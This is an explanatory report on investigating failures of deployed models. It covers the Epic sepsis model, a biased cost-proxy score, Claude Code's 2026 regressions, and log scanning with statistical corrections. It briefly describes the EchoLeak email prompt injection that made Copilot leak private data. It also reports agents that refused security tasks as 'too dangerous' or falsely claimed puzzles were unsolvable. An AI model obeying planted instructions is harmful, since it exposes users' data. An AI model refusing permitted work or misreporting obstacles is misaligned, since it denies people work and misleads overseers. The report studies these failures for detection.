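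Ansari and colleagues demonstrated this effect by altering the records behind a published model to simulate doctors treating more of the flagged patients, with some of the treatments working. The model's measured performance fell sharply. A hospital that took such a drop as a sign that its model was failing might retrain it or switch it off, even though it was helping patients.

Withholding alerts for some patients at random would give a measurement unaffected by the alerts, but those patients may come to harm. Tracking the hospital's overall illness rate is safer, but the rate can stay flat because doctors ignore the alerts or have no effective treatment. Ansari and colleagues propose estimating how many illnesses the treatments prevented and adding them back. In the example, the alerts prevented 30 illnesses among 150 flagged patients, or 20%. Adding this to the measured 20% gives the true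 rate of 40%.

The correction worked well in the researchers' simulations. In a real hospital, it depends on a good estimate of the treatment's effect, and the researchers acknowledge that nobody can test whether such an estimate has left out an important difference between treated and untreated patients. The correction also applies only to models that make one yes-or-no prediction per patient or hospital stay.

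### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes hospital records software, released a model that scores a patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), researchers at the University of Michigan compared the model's scores with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019.

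Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or 7%. The model's AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, was 0.63; random guessing would give 0.5. At an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67%. About 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis. Only 183 of the patients it correctly flagged had not received antibiotics in time, the group for whom an alert could have made the most difference.

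The researchers measured a substantially worse AUROC for Epic's sepsis prediction tool than Epic had reported. One of them, Karandeep Singh, said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong. The company had defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise and of little clinical meaning. Two teams that disagree about a model's accuracy should first check that they define the outcome the same way.

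A drift alarm might not have detected this, because it compares a model's current behavior with a baseline, and a model that performs badly from its first day has a bad baseline. Its scores can arrive every 15 minutes without a technical error and remain stable. Finding the problem required comparing the scores with independently defined cases of sepsis.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which each hospital can tune on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it at four health systems on 227,091 patient encounters. The new version's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. By August 2025, organisations running 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

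The new version still raises many false alarms, though the rate depends on how one measures it. At Michigan, with the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, 13% of flagged encounters involved sepsis. About one in 69 individual alerts was followed by sepsis within four hours. Both figures are correct, but the second is closer to the experience of a nurse who has to respond to each alert.

The figures also varied with the mix of patients at each hospital. The AUROC was 0.90 and 0.92 at the two systems where most sepsis cases began in the emergency department, and 0.82 and 0.85 at the two where most began later. Wong and colleagues think that sepsis which starts in hospital is harder to predict. If so, a hospital's AUROC could fall when it begins admitting more complex patients, without any fault in the model. MetroHealth in Cleveland had the highest AUROC, but only 20% of its flagged encounters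 involved sepsis, compared with 26% at Oregon Health & Science University, where sepsis was more than three times as common.

The model's own alerts may have affected these results too, this time by making the model look better. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, so an alert that prompted those orders could help get itself counted as correct. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates stayed close to their historical levels after the switch, which suggests the effect was small. But all four systems had already been using the old version's alerts, so their historical rates may contain some of the same bias.

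*From Algorithm to Bedside*, a 2026 guide for clinicians, says most clinical models are never systematically re-evaluated after deployment. Hospitals could at least decide in advance what would trigger a re-evaluation. *SMART*, a 2026 template for documenting clinical AI, includes an example plan with quarterly reviews and a full revalidation if the AUROC drops below 0.72 or the disease's prevalence changes by more than 10%. That AUROC threshold is for a different model, but a hospital with a similar rule and sound outcome data would have caught the first sepsis model at its first review.

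### A score that predicted the wrong thing

A model can also predict its target well and still fail because the target is wrong. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial risk score that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The study used one academic hospital's records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically selected patients for its programme if they scored above the 97th percentile, and asked family doctors to consider those above the 55th.

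Among patients with the same score, at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same help. The score used the predicted cost of a patient's care as a substitute for how ill the patient would be. Black patients had 58% more active illnesses on average than White patients, but their care cost only 12% more. The researchers attribute this gap to unequal access to care. They calculated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

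A dashboard comparing predicted costs with actual costs could have shown nothing wrong for years. The researchers found the problem because they had a separate measure of health, taken from diagnoses and laboratory results, and looked at it separately for each group.

The 2026 paper *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cautions that the study covered one algorithm at one medical centre. But according to *Common healthcare algorithm biased* in Becker's Hospital Review, the manufacturer repeated the analysis on its national data for nearly 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias, so the problem wasn't limited to that hospital.

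The shop can run a similar check on a small scale. Its dashboard counts a chat as solved if the customer never asks for a human. The team could take 200 "solved" chats about deliveries and 200 about returns, and look up how many of those customers phoned or emailed about the same order within a week. If 5% of the delivery customers and 30% of the returns customers did, the dashboard has been counting many chats as solved when the customer gave up.

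## Establishing what was running and what had changed

The shop can learn from a count of abandoned chats that its chatbot is failing customers, but the team still has to find out which system gave the bad replies. The employee reported that a customer asked about a parcel at 16:20 on Tuesday 10 March and got a general answer about delivery times. If the team investigates two weeks later, the model, the prompt and the order lookup may all have changed, so testing the current chatbot could miss whatever went wrong that afternoon.

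### Reconstructing the system as it ran

For the time of the report, the team needs to know:

- the exact model version, because a name such as "latest" points to whatever version the provider currently offers
- the version of the software around the model
- the full system prompt as the software sent it, including anything it filled in, such as the date
- feature flags, which are switches that turn a function on for some users without a new release
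- default settings, and whether the user had changed them
- routing, meaning which model and which servers handled the request
- data sources, such as the help pages and the courier's tracking feed
- suppliers' updates, including ones the shop never asked for

People often record which model was running but not the software or system prompt used with it. *Latest update broke output limits, confirmed by downgrade*, a post on Google's developer forum, describes large coding tasks that hit an output limit after an update to the editing software. The problem stopped when the user went back to the old version, returned when they updated again, and stopped when they went back a second time. Nobody has confirmed the report, but a record that named only the model would have shown no difference between the good and bad runs. The system prompt matters just as much. Ezell and colleagues cite a change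 to the prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok in May 2025, after which Grok brought up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations.

Settings files are a poor guide to what ran. Anthropic's *Changelog*, the release notes for its coding agent Claude Code, lists March 2026 fixes for several faults of this kind. Feature flags that the program read early in startup never refreshed, so old values persisted from one session to the next. Unrelated writes to the settings could reset the effort level a user had chosen. On some cloud platforms, subagents (helpers that the main agent starts for part of a job) silently ran on older models than the user had asked for. Users affected by any of these faults could have unknowingly described their setup incorrectly.

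The request the software sent is much better evidence. If the shop has logged it, the team can read the prompt and settings directly. Otherwise the team has to reconstruct them from the release history, the prompt's edit history and the provider's notices.

### Comparing the documents with the live system

Documentation describes the system that someone meant to run or once tested. One example is a model card, a developer's summary of a model's intended uses, tests and limits. The team can check each factual statement in the documentation against the live system. For the shop, that might produce the following list.

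| Document | What it states | What the team finds | What to check next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | The developer tested English, Spanish and German | 1% of customers write in Portuguese | Whether replies in Portuguese are worse |
| Specification | Replies to delivery questions cite the order | 70% of them do | Which replies leave it out |
| Provider's release notes | A new model version came out on 2 March | The shop's software asks for "latest" | Whether the shop changed models that day without noticing |
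| Risk assessment | The chatbot can read orders but not change them | A tool for cancelling orders is switched on | Whether it has cancelled any |
| Earlier test report | The chatbot passed its tests in January | Someone added a line about brevity on 5 March | Whether it still passes with the current prompt |

A mismatch may have nothing to do with the complaint. The cancellation tool, for example, doesn't explain the vague replies, although the shop should still deal with it quickly. Sometimes the document is out of date and the system is fine. It makes sense to start with mismatches that could cause the symptom, such as the new model version and the line about brevity.

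Old test results are especially suspect because people keep citing them after the system has changed. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* quotes a commenter who objected that Anthropic had changed Claude Code's system prompt after publishing benchmark scores obtained with an older one.

### Building the timeline and the exposure table

The timeline should begin well before the earliest complaint, since people can take days to notice a fault. For every change, the team records when it reached users, which users it reached and when it ended. The date a programmer finished the code is much less useful, because a release can take days to reach everyone. The timeline should also include fixes, experiments, reversals and outside changes such as a new courier.

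An exposure table then shows which changes could have affected which requests. Suppose the shop's team finds three candidates: the order lookup has been rejecting requests in busy hours since 3 March, the line about brevity has applied to every chat since 5 March, and orders with a new courier have lacked a status since 9 March. None of them could have caused a vague reply on 2 March. If the parcel was with the new courier, all three could have affected the reply on 10 March.

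The employee repeated the question in the afternoon and again the next morning, and got the general answer only in the afternoon. The line about brevity was in the prompt both times, so it can't explain the difference by itself. The lookup limit can, because it applies only in busy hours, but there were too few attempts to be sure.

### Claude Code in March and April 2026

Claude Code is a harness that people install on their computers and that sends requests to Anthropic's models. Anthropic says it immediately confirmed that the problem had not affected the servers running the models or the API, the interface through which other companies' software uses the models. That left the harness and its settings, where the company eventually found three causes.

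The earliest change came on 4 March, when Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort from high to medium. Effort is a setting that Claude Code sends with each request to control how much the model reasons. More reasoning generally produces better work but takes longer. Anthropic lowered the default because the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the program appeared to freeze. In internal tests, medium effort had been slightly worse but much faster on most tasks. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to see and change, but most people kept the default, and the company reversed the decision on 7 April.

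On 26 March, Anthropic introduced a bug while trying to make it cheaper to return to an old session. The fault developed in several steps:

1. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so that the model can see why it made each edit.
2. Anthropic's servers also keep a temporary copy of the processed conversation, called a cache, which makes the next request faster and cheaper. They delete it after a period of inactivity.
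3. If a session had been idle for more than an hour, the servers would have to process the whole conversation again. Anthropic decided to remove the old reasoning once at that point, to shorten the request.
4. The software removed it on every later turn as well. Each request told the server to keep only the latest block of reasoning.
5. If the user sent a message while the model was in the middle of using a tool, the model lost its reasoning from the current task too.

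The model kept working with less and less record of why it had done things, and users saw it forget, repeat itself and choose odd tools. The conversation also kept changing, so it no longer matched the cached copy. Anthropic believes this is why some users reported reaching their usage limits unusually fast. Someone sorting complaints by topic would probably have separated the ones about forgetfulness from the ones about usage limits. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

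The last change was a length limit that Anthropic added to the system prompt on 16 April because its new model, Opus 4.7, tended to write a lot. The limit capped text between tool calls at 25 words and final answers at 100, unless the task needed more detail. Combined with other prompt changes, it made the model's coding worse, and Anthropic removed it on 20 April.

| Change | Exposed sessions | 4–25 March | 26 March–6 April | 7–9 April | 10–15 April | 16–19 April |
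|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium effort by default | Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, if the user kept the default | Yes | Yes | Perhaps Pro and Max | Perhaps Pro and Max | Perhaps Pro and Max |
| Reasoning cleared every turn | Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, after an hour idle | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Length limit in the prompt | Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 | No | No | No | No | Yes |

An investigator can use the table by finding the column for the date of a complaint and checking whether the user belongs to each exposed group. A complaint of shallow work on 12 March could involve only the effort default, and only if the user had kept it. A complaint on 2 April that the model had forgotten its own plan could involve both the effort default and the clearing bug, so the investigator should next check whether the session had been idle for an hour. A user who had chosen high effort and never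 left a session idle was not exposed to anything in the table before 16 April, so a complaint they made before then needs another explanation.

An example with invented numbers shows why these changes looked like one broad decline. Suppose 70% of sessions used the default effort and 20% had been idle for over an hour, independently of each other. Between 26 March and 6 April, 56% of sessions would have had only the lower effort, 6% only the clearing bug, 14% both and 24% neither. Users in about three quarters of sessions would have had a reason to complain, but the reasons would have differed. If Anthropic had then restored high effort for everybody, a fifth of sessions would still have had the clearing bug, and investigators might have wrongly concluded that effort had never been the problem. The length limit reached everyone a few days after the clearing bug was gone. Measuring the effect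 of the clearing bug alone would mean comparing the 6% with the 24%, which requires a record of effort and idle time for each session.

People with access to such records can settle some questions quickly. When a user sent identifiers for five sessions, Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team replied on the forum Hacker News, as bcherny, that every request had used high effort, so the default effort setting wasn't responsible. On the turns where the model had made up facts, such as a software version, it had not reasoned at all. He suspected adaptive thinking, a feature that lets the model set how much it reasons on each turn. Anthropic's published account doesn't include adaptive thinking among its three causes, so those causes may not explain every complaint.

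### Where the official dates disagree

The entries for Pro and Max, two of Anthropic's subscription plans, are uncertain because the company's documents conflict. Its account of the investigation dates the reversal of the effort change to 7 April. But according to the *Changelog* (2026), that day's release raised the default only for people using an API key or a cloud provider and for Team and Enterprise customers. *Week 17 · April 20–24, 2026* (2026) then announces that the default for Pro and Max subscribers on the older models "is now `high` (was `medium`)". If the release notes are right, these subscribers had the lower default for about two weeks longer than the account of the investigation suggests, and it may well have affected a Max user who complained on 12 April.

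The notes also describe the start of the change incompletely. The entry for version 2.1.68 mentions medium effort only for Max and Team subscribers on Opus 4.6. Later notes imply that Pro, Enterprise and API-key users had it too, so an investigator who relied on the first entry would have wrongly ruled out medium effort for those users.

Dates alone can't establish who had the clearing bug either. Anthropic fixed it in version 2.1.101, and anyone who hadn't installed that version on 10 April presumably still had the bug. Sessions started earlier and left open probably had it too. The exposure table is more reliable if it uses version numbers wherever the logs contain them.

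### Why Anthropic's staff could not reproduce the clearing bug

The bug occurred only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, and people testing a program usually start a new session. Anthropic was also running an internal experiment with message queues on its servers, which made the bug harder to reproduce. A separate change to how the program displayed the model's reasoning hid the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version.

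So the staff's own use was weak evidence that users were mistaken. A team that can't reproduce a complaint should add its test machines to the exposure table as another group of users, and check that the machines have the same version, flags and session history as the person who complained. Anthropic has since said more of its staff will use the exact public version.

A condition that is rare across all sessions can still affect most of one user's work. Anthropic called idle sessions a corner case, but Simon Willison had 11 Claude Code sessions open that he had left for an hour or more, after closing dozens of others. He estimated that he spent more time in such sessions than in fresh ones.

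The bug also got through human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. It arose from the way Claude Code, the API and the model's reasoning worked together, so the code for any one of them could look correct. Finding and confirming it took more than a week. Anthropic later gave its automated reviewer the faulty code, along with the other code needed for context. The reviewer found the bug when running on Opus 4.7, but not on Opus 4.6. This is encouraging, though Anthropic already knew which code was faulty and doesn't report how often the reviewer flags sound code.

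### How a line-by-line test exposed the length limit

Anthropic had tested the length limit for several weeks and seen no decline in the evaluations it ran. During the investigation, it used a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the system prompt to see what each one did (ablation). One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company withdrew the limit.

A drop that small is easy to miss. If a model normally solves 70% of coding tasks and a new prompt lowers this to 67%, detecting the drop takes about 3,800 attempts with each prompt, by the sample-size formula used earlier for the shop's chats. Testing both prompts on the same tasks reduces that number, but a single run through a few hundred tasks could still easily show no difference.

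The 3% figure comes from one evaluation out of an unstated number, and the worst result in a large set will often look bad by chance. Anthropic also doesn't give the number of attempts or the margin of error. But the drop appeared in two models, which makes chance a less likely explanation, and removing one instruction had little downside, so the company was right to act without more proof. It now plans to run a broad set of evaluations for each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt.

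### Changes that nobody wrote down, and coincidences

Even a careful timeline will have gaps. The release notes for late March don't mention that Claude Code had begun clearing old reasoning from idle sessions. The long list of fixes for version 2.1.101 omits the repair, and the notes for 16 April omit the length limit. Ten version numbers between 2.1.75 and 2.1.114 have no entry. Someone apparently used one of them, 2.1.100, because a later note lists it as the source of a keyboard bug.

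Users may also be unable to see which model is handling their tasks. InfoQ reports complaints on Reddit that Claude Code passed tasks to Haiku, a smaller model, more often than people expected, and that only the detailed logs showed this. Another user claimed that the length instructions were still in the prompt after Anthropic said it had removed them. A copy of the prompt as sent would show whether that was true, and Claude Code has had an option to log full requests since version 2.1.111.

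When several changes arrive together, their timing doesn't show which one caused a problem. Opus 4.7 came out on the same day as the length limit, and people who switched to it got a new default effort called "xhigh", one step above high (Anthropic, 2026). If a subscriber's results changed that day, the new model, the extra reasoning and the shorter answers could all have contributed, possibly in opposite directions. The usage-limit complaints may also have had more than one cause. On 1 April, Anthropic fixed two other bugs that made sessions lose their cache, one of them present since version 2.1.69. Those bugs may have used up some people's limits too, although Anthropic mentions only the clearing bug in its account.

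When a product changes this often, a release shortly before someone notices a problem is very weak evidence that the release caused it. Anthropic's notes list 30 releases between 13 March and 18 April, on 23 of the 37 days. Someone who noticed a problem on a random day in that period would have had about a four-in-five chance of finding a release from that day or the day before.

A disputed example is `redact-thinking`, a request header that hides the model's reasoning from the user's screen. TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks* reported an outside analysis that found the header's introduction coincided with worse performance. Cherny, again as bcherny, answered that the header changed only the display and had no effect on how much the model reasoned. That is plausible, but a display-only change may still belong on the timeline, since a display change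 helped hide the clearing bug from Anthropic's staff. A better way to test any suspected change is to check whether people who had it did worse than similar people who didn't, over the same days.

### What to keep for a later investigation

Most of these questions would be easy to answer with the right records, but many such records can't be recreated afterwards. Ezell and colleagues recommend that the developers and operators of AI agents keep full activity logs, covering the inputs and outputs of each component as well as the conversation the user saw. The logs include prompts, retrieved documents, reasoning, tool calls and any filter decisions. Each entry needs a time, anonymised identifiers for the user and session, and the version of the component that produced it.

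They also want a change log for every model version, covering training data, feedback, training methods and changes to the surrounding software. To rerun an incident, investigators need the exact version, the random seed (the number that starts the sequence of random draws) and settings such as temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are. For tools, operators should keep the version, the instructions the agent received, any errors, and the tool's state before, during and after use. If an agent buys the wrong item, for example, investigators will want to know what was already in the shopping basket.

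Ezell and colleagues use EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported in 2025, to show what happens without such records. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal private data. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from public information whether Copilot had failed to distinguish the hidden instructions from the user's or had recognised them and complied anyway. The two possibilities call for different repairs. An outside investigator would need the activity logs, the model's reasoning and the record of changes to Copilot's defences to find out which had happened and to judge whether Microsoft's repair was adequate.

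Keeping all logs forever is expensive, and it is bad for privacy because logs contain whatever people typed. Ezell and colleagues suggest a default retention period that operators can extend when an investigation begins, and longer storage for riskier uses, such as agents that handle money. They note that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default in 2025, and that some business customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements that the companies would store nothing.

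Thirty days of logs can be too little when a complaint takes a long time to emerge. A company that opened its investigation on 7 April 2026 with 30 days of logs would have had nothing from before 8 March, and so no baseline from before the effort change on 4 March. The shop could avoid this by keeping a small random sample of chats for a year, with names and addresses removed. It could also keep the model version, prompt version, flags and settings for every request, even after deleting the text. These records take up little space, contain almost nothing personal, and are enough to fill in most of an exposure table.

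## Reading the logs of a live system

Once the shop knows which model, prompt and settings produced a reply, the team can examine the transcripts, which hold each session's inputs, outputs and tool calls. At two minutes per chat, one person would need more than six working weeks to read one week's 8,000 chats, so the team has to choose which ones to read and use software to search the rest.

### A procedure in seven steps

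*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) sets out a procedure for analysing logs, written by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart CAISI, the evaluation group METR and several other organisations. The steps are to define the purpose, build a database of logs, explore it, refine the question, develop a scanner, validate it and use the results. A scanner is a program or language model that searches transcripts for a defined pattern.

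The paper's example begins with test scores that looked too low. The researchers had given AI agents 40 security puzzles, in which the agent has to find a hidden piece of text, and had run each puzzle ten times. To find out whether something had made the scores invalid, they put the transcripts in a database, removed incomplete runs and standardised the labels for model, task and score.

Then they read some of the low-scoring transcripts. In several, the agent had called a key step "too dangerous" and declined to do it, or had stopped halfway. To estimate roughly how often this happened, they searched the agents' messages for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The search found a few refusals but missed others, which they found by reading more transcripts. Models of different generations refused in different words, and some refused clearly without using any of the three phrases.

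By now the researchers could replace "can we trust these scores?" with a narrower question: did the agents fail because they refused? They wrote instructions for a language model to read each transcript and choose one of four categories:

- no refusal
- partial refusal, where the agent objects but still makes real progress
- indirect refusal, where it avoids the task without saying so
- critical refusal, where it never attempts the task

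The scanner had to read whole transcripts because an agent can refuse at first and comply later. In a trial on a handful of transcripts, the scanning model sometimes continued working on the puzzle instead of grading the attempt, so the researchers made its role clearer in the prompt.

To validate the scanner, a researcher labelled a quarter of the dataset by hand, and the scanner's labels matched 99% of the time. The review still found agents that had given up while claiming that the puzzle was unsolvable or the test environment was broken. The definition of indirect refusal hadn't included this behaviour, so the researchers added it. High agreement with a set of labels doesn't guarantee that the labels cover everything that matters. The 99% figure is best treated as an illustration, because one person did the labelling and the paper names two different models as the scanner.

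The last step is ordinary statistical analysis, such as testing whether refusals predict failure or whether some tasks cause more refusals. Dubois and colleagues advise drawing conclusions from rates across all transcripts and using individual transcripts to illustrate them.

### What is different about live traffic

In an evaluation, the researchers know the task and the correct answer, and they can run the same puzzle ten times. The shop has no score that separates its successful chats from its failed ones, often has to guess what the customer wanted, and sees each conversation only once. For example, a customer who writes "ok thanks" may have got an answer or may have given up.

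Some steps for cleaning the logs can remove evidence. Dropping incomplete runs makes sense when a test machine has crashed, but a live chat that breaks off after two vague replies may be what the team is looking for. Keyword searches also pick up more noise in live logs. A shop's chatbot often apologises for late parcels, so a search for "sorry" would match thousands of good replies.

The mix of questions in a live system also changes over time, unlike in a benchmark. Some customers write many times, so if one customer has 15 bad chats because of a single broken order, the team has found only one affected customer.

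### Which transcripts to read

To estimate how common a fault is, the team needs a random sample, in which every chat has the same chance of selection. Suppose the team draws 200 chats and finds that the chatbot gave the wrong return period in 12. The estimated rate is 6%, plus or minus about 3.3 percentage points at 95% confidence. If the team finds no such errors, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/200, or 1.5%.

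Random samples are also a good way to find out what kinds of failure exist. Roig (2025), in *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, read 900 transcripts by hand, a random 30 for each of three models on each of ten tasks. He started without categories and noted recurring patterns. For example, models that couldn't find the item they had been told to use would substitute a similar one. Thirty transcripts are enough to reveal common failures, but a failure that happens 5% of the time has a 21% chance (0.95³⁰) of not appearing in any of them.

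To find rarer problems, the team should choose transcripts deliberately. Dubois and colleagues suggest the longest and shortest ones, those with tool errors, those that nearly hit a limit, and successes that took suspiciously few steps. They also recommend reading extra cases from small but critical groups, such as conversations about a mental health crisis.

A sample chosen this way can't give a rate by itself, because the team picked the chats for being unusual. Suppose 400 of the week's 8,000 chats ran to more than ten messages. The team reads 100 of these and finds a fault in 30, then reads 100 of the 7,600 shorter chats and finds a fault in 5. That makes 35 faults in 200 chats, or 17.5%, but long chats make up half the sample and only a twentieth of the traffic. Weighting each group by its true size gives

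(400 × 30% + 7,600 × 5%) / 8,000 = 6.25%.

This correction works because the team sampled at random within each group and knows the group sizes. If someone had opened whichever chats looked odd, the team wouldn't know each chat's chance of being selected, and no weighting could correct the figure.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a live system at Pinterest that applies the same idea every day to estimate what share of views go to content that breaks a policy. The system is more likely to pick items that many people saw or that another model rates as risky, but every other item keeps a small chance of being picked. It records each item's chance of selection and divides by it when calculating the rate. The risk score affects only which items the system picks, and a separate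 language model labels whether each one breaks the policy. Across policies, the estimated rates correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports, which is another reason not to estimate a fault's size from complaints.

### Finding a step that never happened

Some faults are omissions, which a search can't match because they leave no text in the logs. For example, the chatbot should have looked up the order, or checked the basket after a customer mentioned an allergy, and didn't.

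One solution comes from the instructions for Insights Generator, a system described by Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues (2026), in *Insights Generator*. The searcher imagines what the transcript would contain if the agent had done the step, searches for that, and then compares the sessions that have it with those that don't. For the shop, this takes four steps:

1. List the sessions where the step should have happened, such as chats in which a logged-in customer with an open order asked about a delivery.
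2. Search those sessions for the trace the step would leave, which here is a call to the order lookup.
3. Read a random sample of the sessions without it, since the chatbot may have had a good reason to skip the step. The customer may have pasted the order status into the chat, for example.
4. Check that the logging worked. If every session from one server lacks lookup calls, the server may simply have failed to record them.

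The team could easily get the first step wrong by counting all chats, which would misclassify thousands of questions about opening hours as skipped lookups.

The search also distinguishes failures that look the same to a customer. The chatbot might give a vague reply because a lookup never started, because it returned an error, or because it succeeded but the chatbot left out the result.

### Correcting a scanner's count

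Suppose the team writes a scanner for replies that ignore the order, runs it on 10,000 transcripts and gets 300 flags, or 3%. The scanner's sensitivity (the share of faulty transcripts it flags) and its false-positive rate (the share of sound ones it flags) together determine the share of all transcripts it flags:

share flagged = sensitivity × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence)

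Solving for prevalence, the true share of faulty transcripts, gives

prevalence = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate).

If the scanner flags 3% of the 10,000 transcripts, and has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 2%, the true share of faulty transcripts is (0.03 − 0.02) / (0.80 − 0.02), or about 1.3%. That is about 128 transcripts, of which the scanner catches 103. It also flags 197 of the 9,872 sound ones. Roughly two flags in three are therefore wrong, even with a low false-positive rate, because sound transcripts are so much more common. For this reason, Dobi and colleagues try to reduce false positives first when they write instructions for their labelling model.

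The 1.3% is less precise than it looks, because the team has to estimate the scanner's error rates from transcripts that people have labelled. Suppose the team used 200 sound transcripts, of which the scanner flagged 4, and 50 faulty ones, of which it flagged 40. The scanner could by chance have flagged 2 or 6 of the 200 instead. Two would raise the estimated prevalence to 2.5%, and six would lower it to zero.

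Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula for this uncertainty. Write p for the share flagged among n transcripts, π for the estimated prevalence, s for the sensitivity measured on m₁ faulty transcripts, and f for the false-positive rate measured on m₀ sound ones. The variance of the estimate is then approximately

[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − π)² × f(1 − f)/m₀ + π² × s(1 − s)/m₁ ] / (s − f)².

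In the example, the three terms in the square brackets are about 0.0000029, 0.0000955 and 0.0000005. The standard error is 1.3 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from zero to about 3.8%. With a small-sample adjustment that Lee and colleagues recommend, the interval runs from zero to 3.5%. So the team can't yet be sure the fault exists.

The middle term, which comes from the false-positive rate, accounts for nearly all the uncertainty, so scanning 100,000 transcripts instead of 10,000 would hardly help. Checking the scanner on 2,000 problem-free transcripts would narrow the interval to between 0.4% and 2.2% if it again flagged 2% of them.

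The team can also get an interval by simulation. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a language model to judge whether pairs of review comments were similar. The study redrew the model's error rates 10,000 times from the range the labelled pairs allowed, corrected the count each time, and kept the middle 95% of the results. It also resampled whole papers instead of single pairs, since pairs from the same paper resemble one another. The shop could resample customers for the same reason.

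No such correction is reliable when the scanner barely distinguishes good transcripts from bad. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when its denominator is small. If sensitivity were 30% and the false-positive rate 20%, the denominator would be their difference, 0.10, and an error of one percentage point in the share flagged would shift the estimate by ten percentage points.

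The correction also assumes that the error rates are the same for all transcripts. If the scanner wrongly flags 2% of problem-free chats in English and 6% in Portuguese, the system will appear to have a fault in Portuguese that doesn't exist. The team should measure the rates separately for any groups it plans to compare, and again whenever it changes the scanner's model or instructions.

A change in a fault's prevalence is easier to measure than the prevalence itself. Suppose the same scanner flags 3% of February's transcripts and 5% of March's. If its error rates stayed the same, most of the uncertainty about false positives cancels, and prevalence rose by about 0.02 / 0.78, or 2.6 points, give or take 0.8. The team can then be fairly confident that the fault became more common.

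### How to find what the scanner missed

Sensitivity is hard to measure from a small sample of unflagged transcripts. In the example, the scanner missed about 25 faulty transcripts among the 9,700 it didn't flag. Someone who read 100 of those 9,700 would most likely find no faulty ones and might wrongly conclude that the scanner misses nothing. Finding none in 100 is compatible with a fault rate of up to 3%, which would be 291 missed transcripts.

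The team can look elsewhere for faulty transcripts to test the scanner on, for example in complaints it has confirmed, or by running a much looser scanner first and reading what it flags. Dubois and colleagues suggest a looser first scan for rare behaviour, and synthetic examples if real ones are too scarce. But faults that customers report may be more obvious than others, so a scanner tested only on those will probably seem more sensitive than it is.

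If a scanner flags nothing, correcting its count can't show how many failures it missed. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes food and drink orders for a Singapore coffee brand. In one batch of 100 test conversations, the automated quality gate reported no failures, but a human reader confirmed 23 distinct defects. With a count of zero, the correction formula gives a prevalence of zero or less, whatever the gate's sensitivity.

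Part of the cause was mundane. A language model scored each conversation for intent, brand voice and personalisation, but nobody had connected those scores to the gate, which failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a hard-coded rule. The model had noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, and 114 of those notes described problems with confirming an order or with the contents of the basket. The scoring form had no category for such problems, so 113 of them ended up under "brand voice". An investigator would have learned far more from the notes than from the dashboard.

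The agent belonged to one small company, and the conversations were simulations weighted towards difficult cases, so the gate's miss rate may not apply elsewhere. Human readers also miss defects. When two people independently checked 80 of the conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9. Zhang and colleagues report that in seven of the eight disagreements, one reader had overlooked a real defect.

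### Having language models propose and test patterns

A scanner finds only what someone has thought to define. Manglik and colleagues built Insights Generator to search for patterns across many agent runs when nobody has a specific fault in mind. A coordinating model divides the work between two kinds of helper, both of them language models:

1. Scouts each read a sample, typically 50 to 200 runs, and propose hypotheses about failures, inefficiencies and omissions.
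2. The coordinator picks the most promising hypotheses.
3. Investigators each test one hypothesis against all the runs or a large sample of them. They use a language model to record whether each run shows the pattern, then compare groups of runs, such as successes and failures.
4. Each investigator marks its hypothesis as confirmed, refuted or inconclusive. Only confirmed findings go into the report, each with a count and quotations from numbered runs.

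If the second reading uses different logs from the first, a pattern has to hold beyond the sample that suggested it. This should rule out many coincidences, though a search this broad will still produce some false findings.

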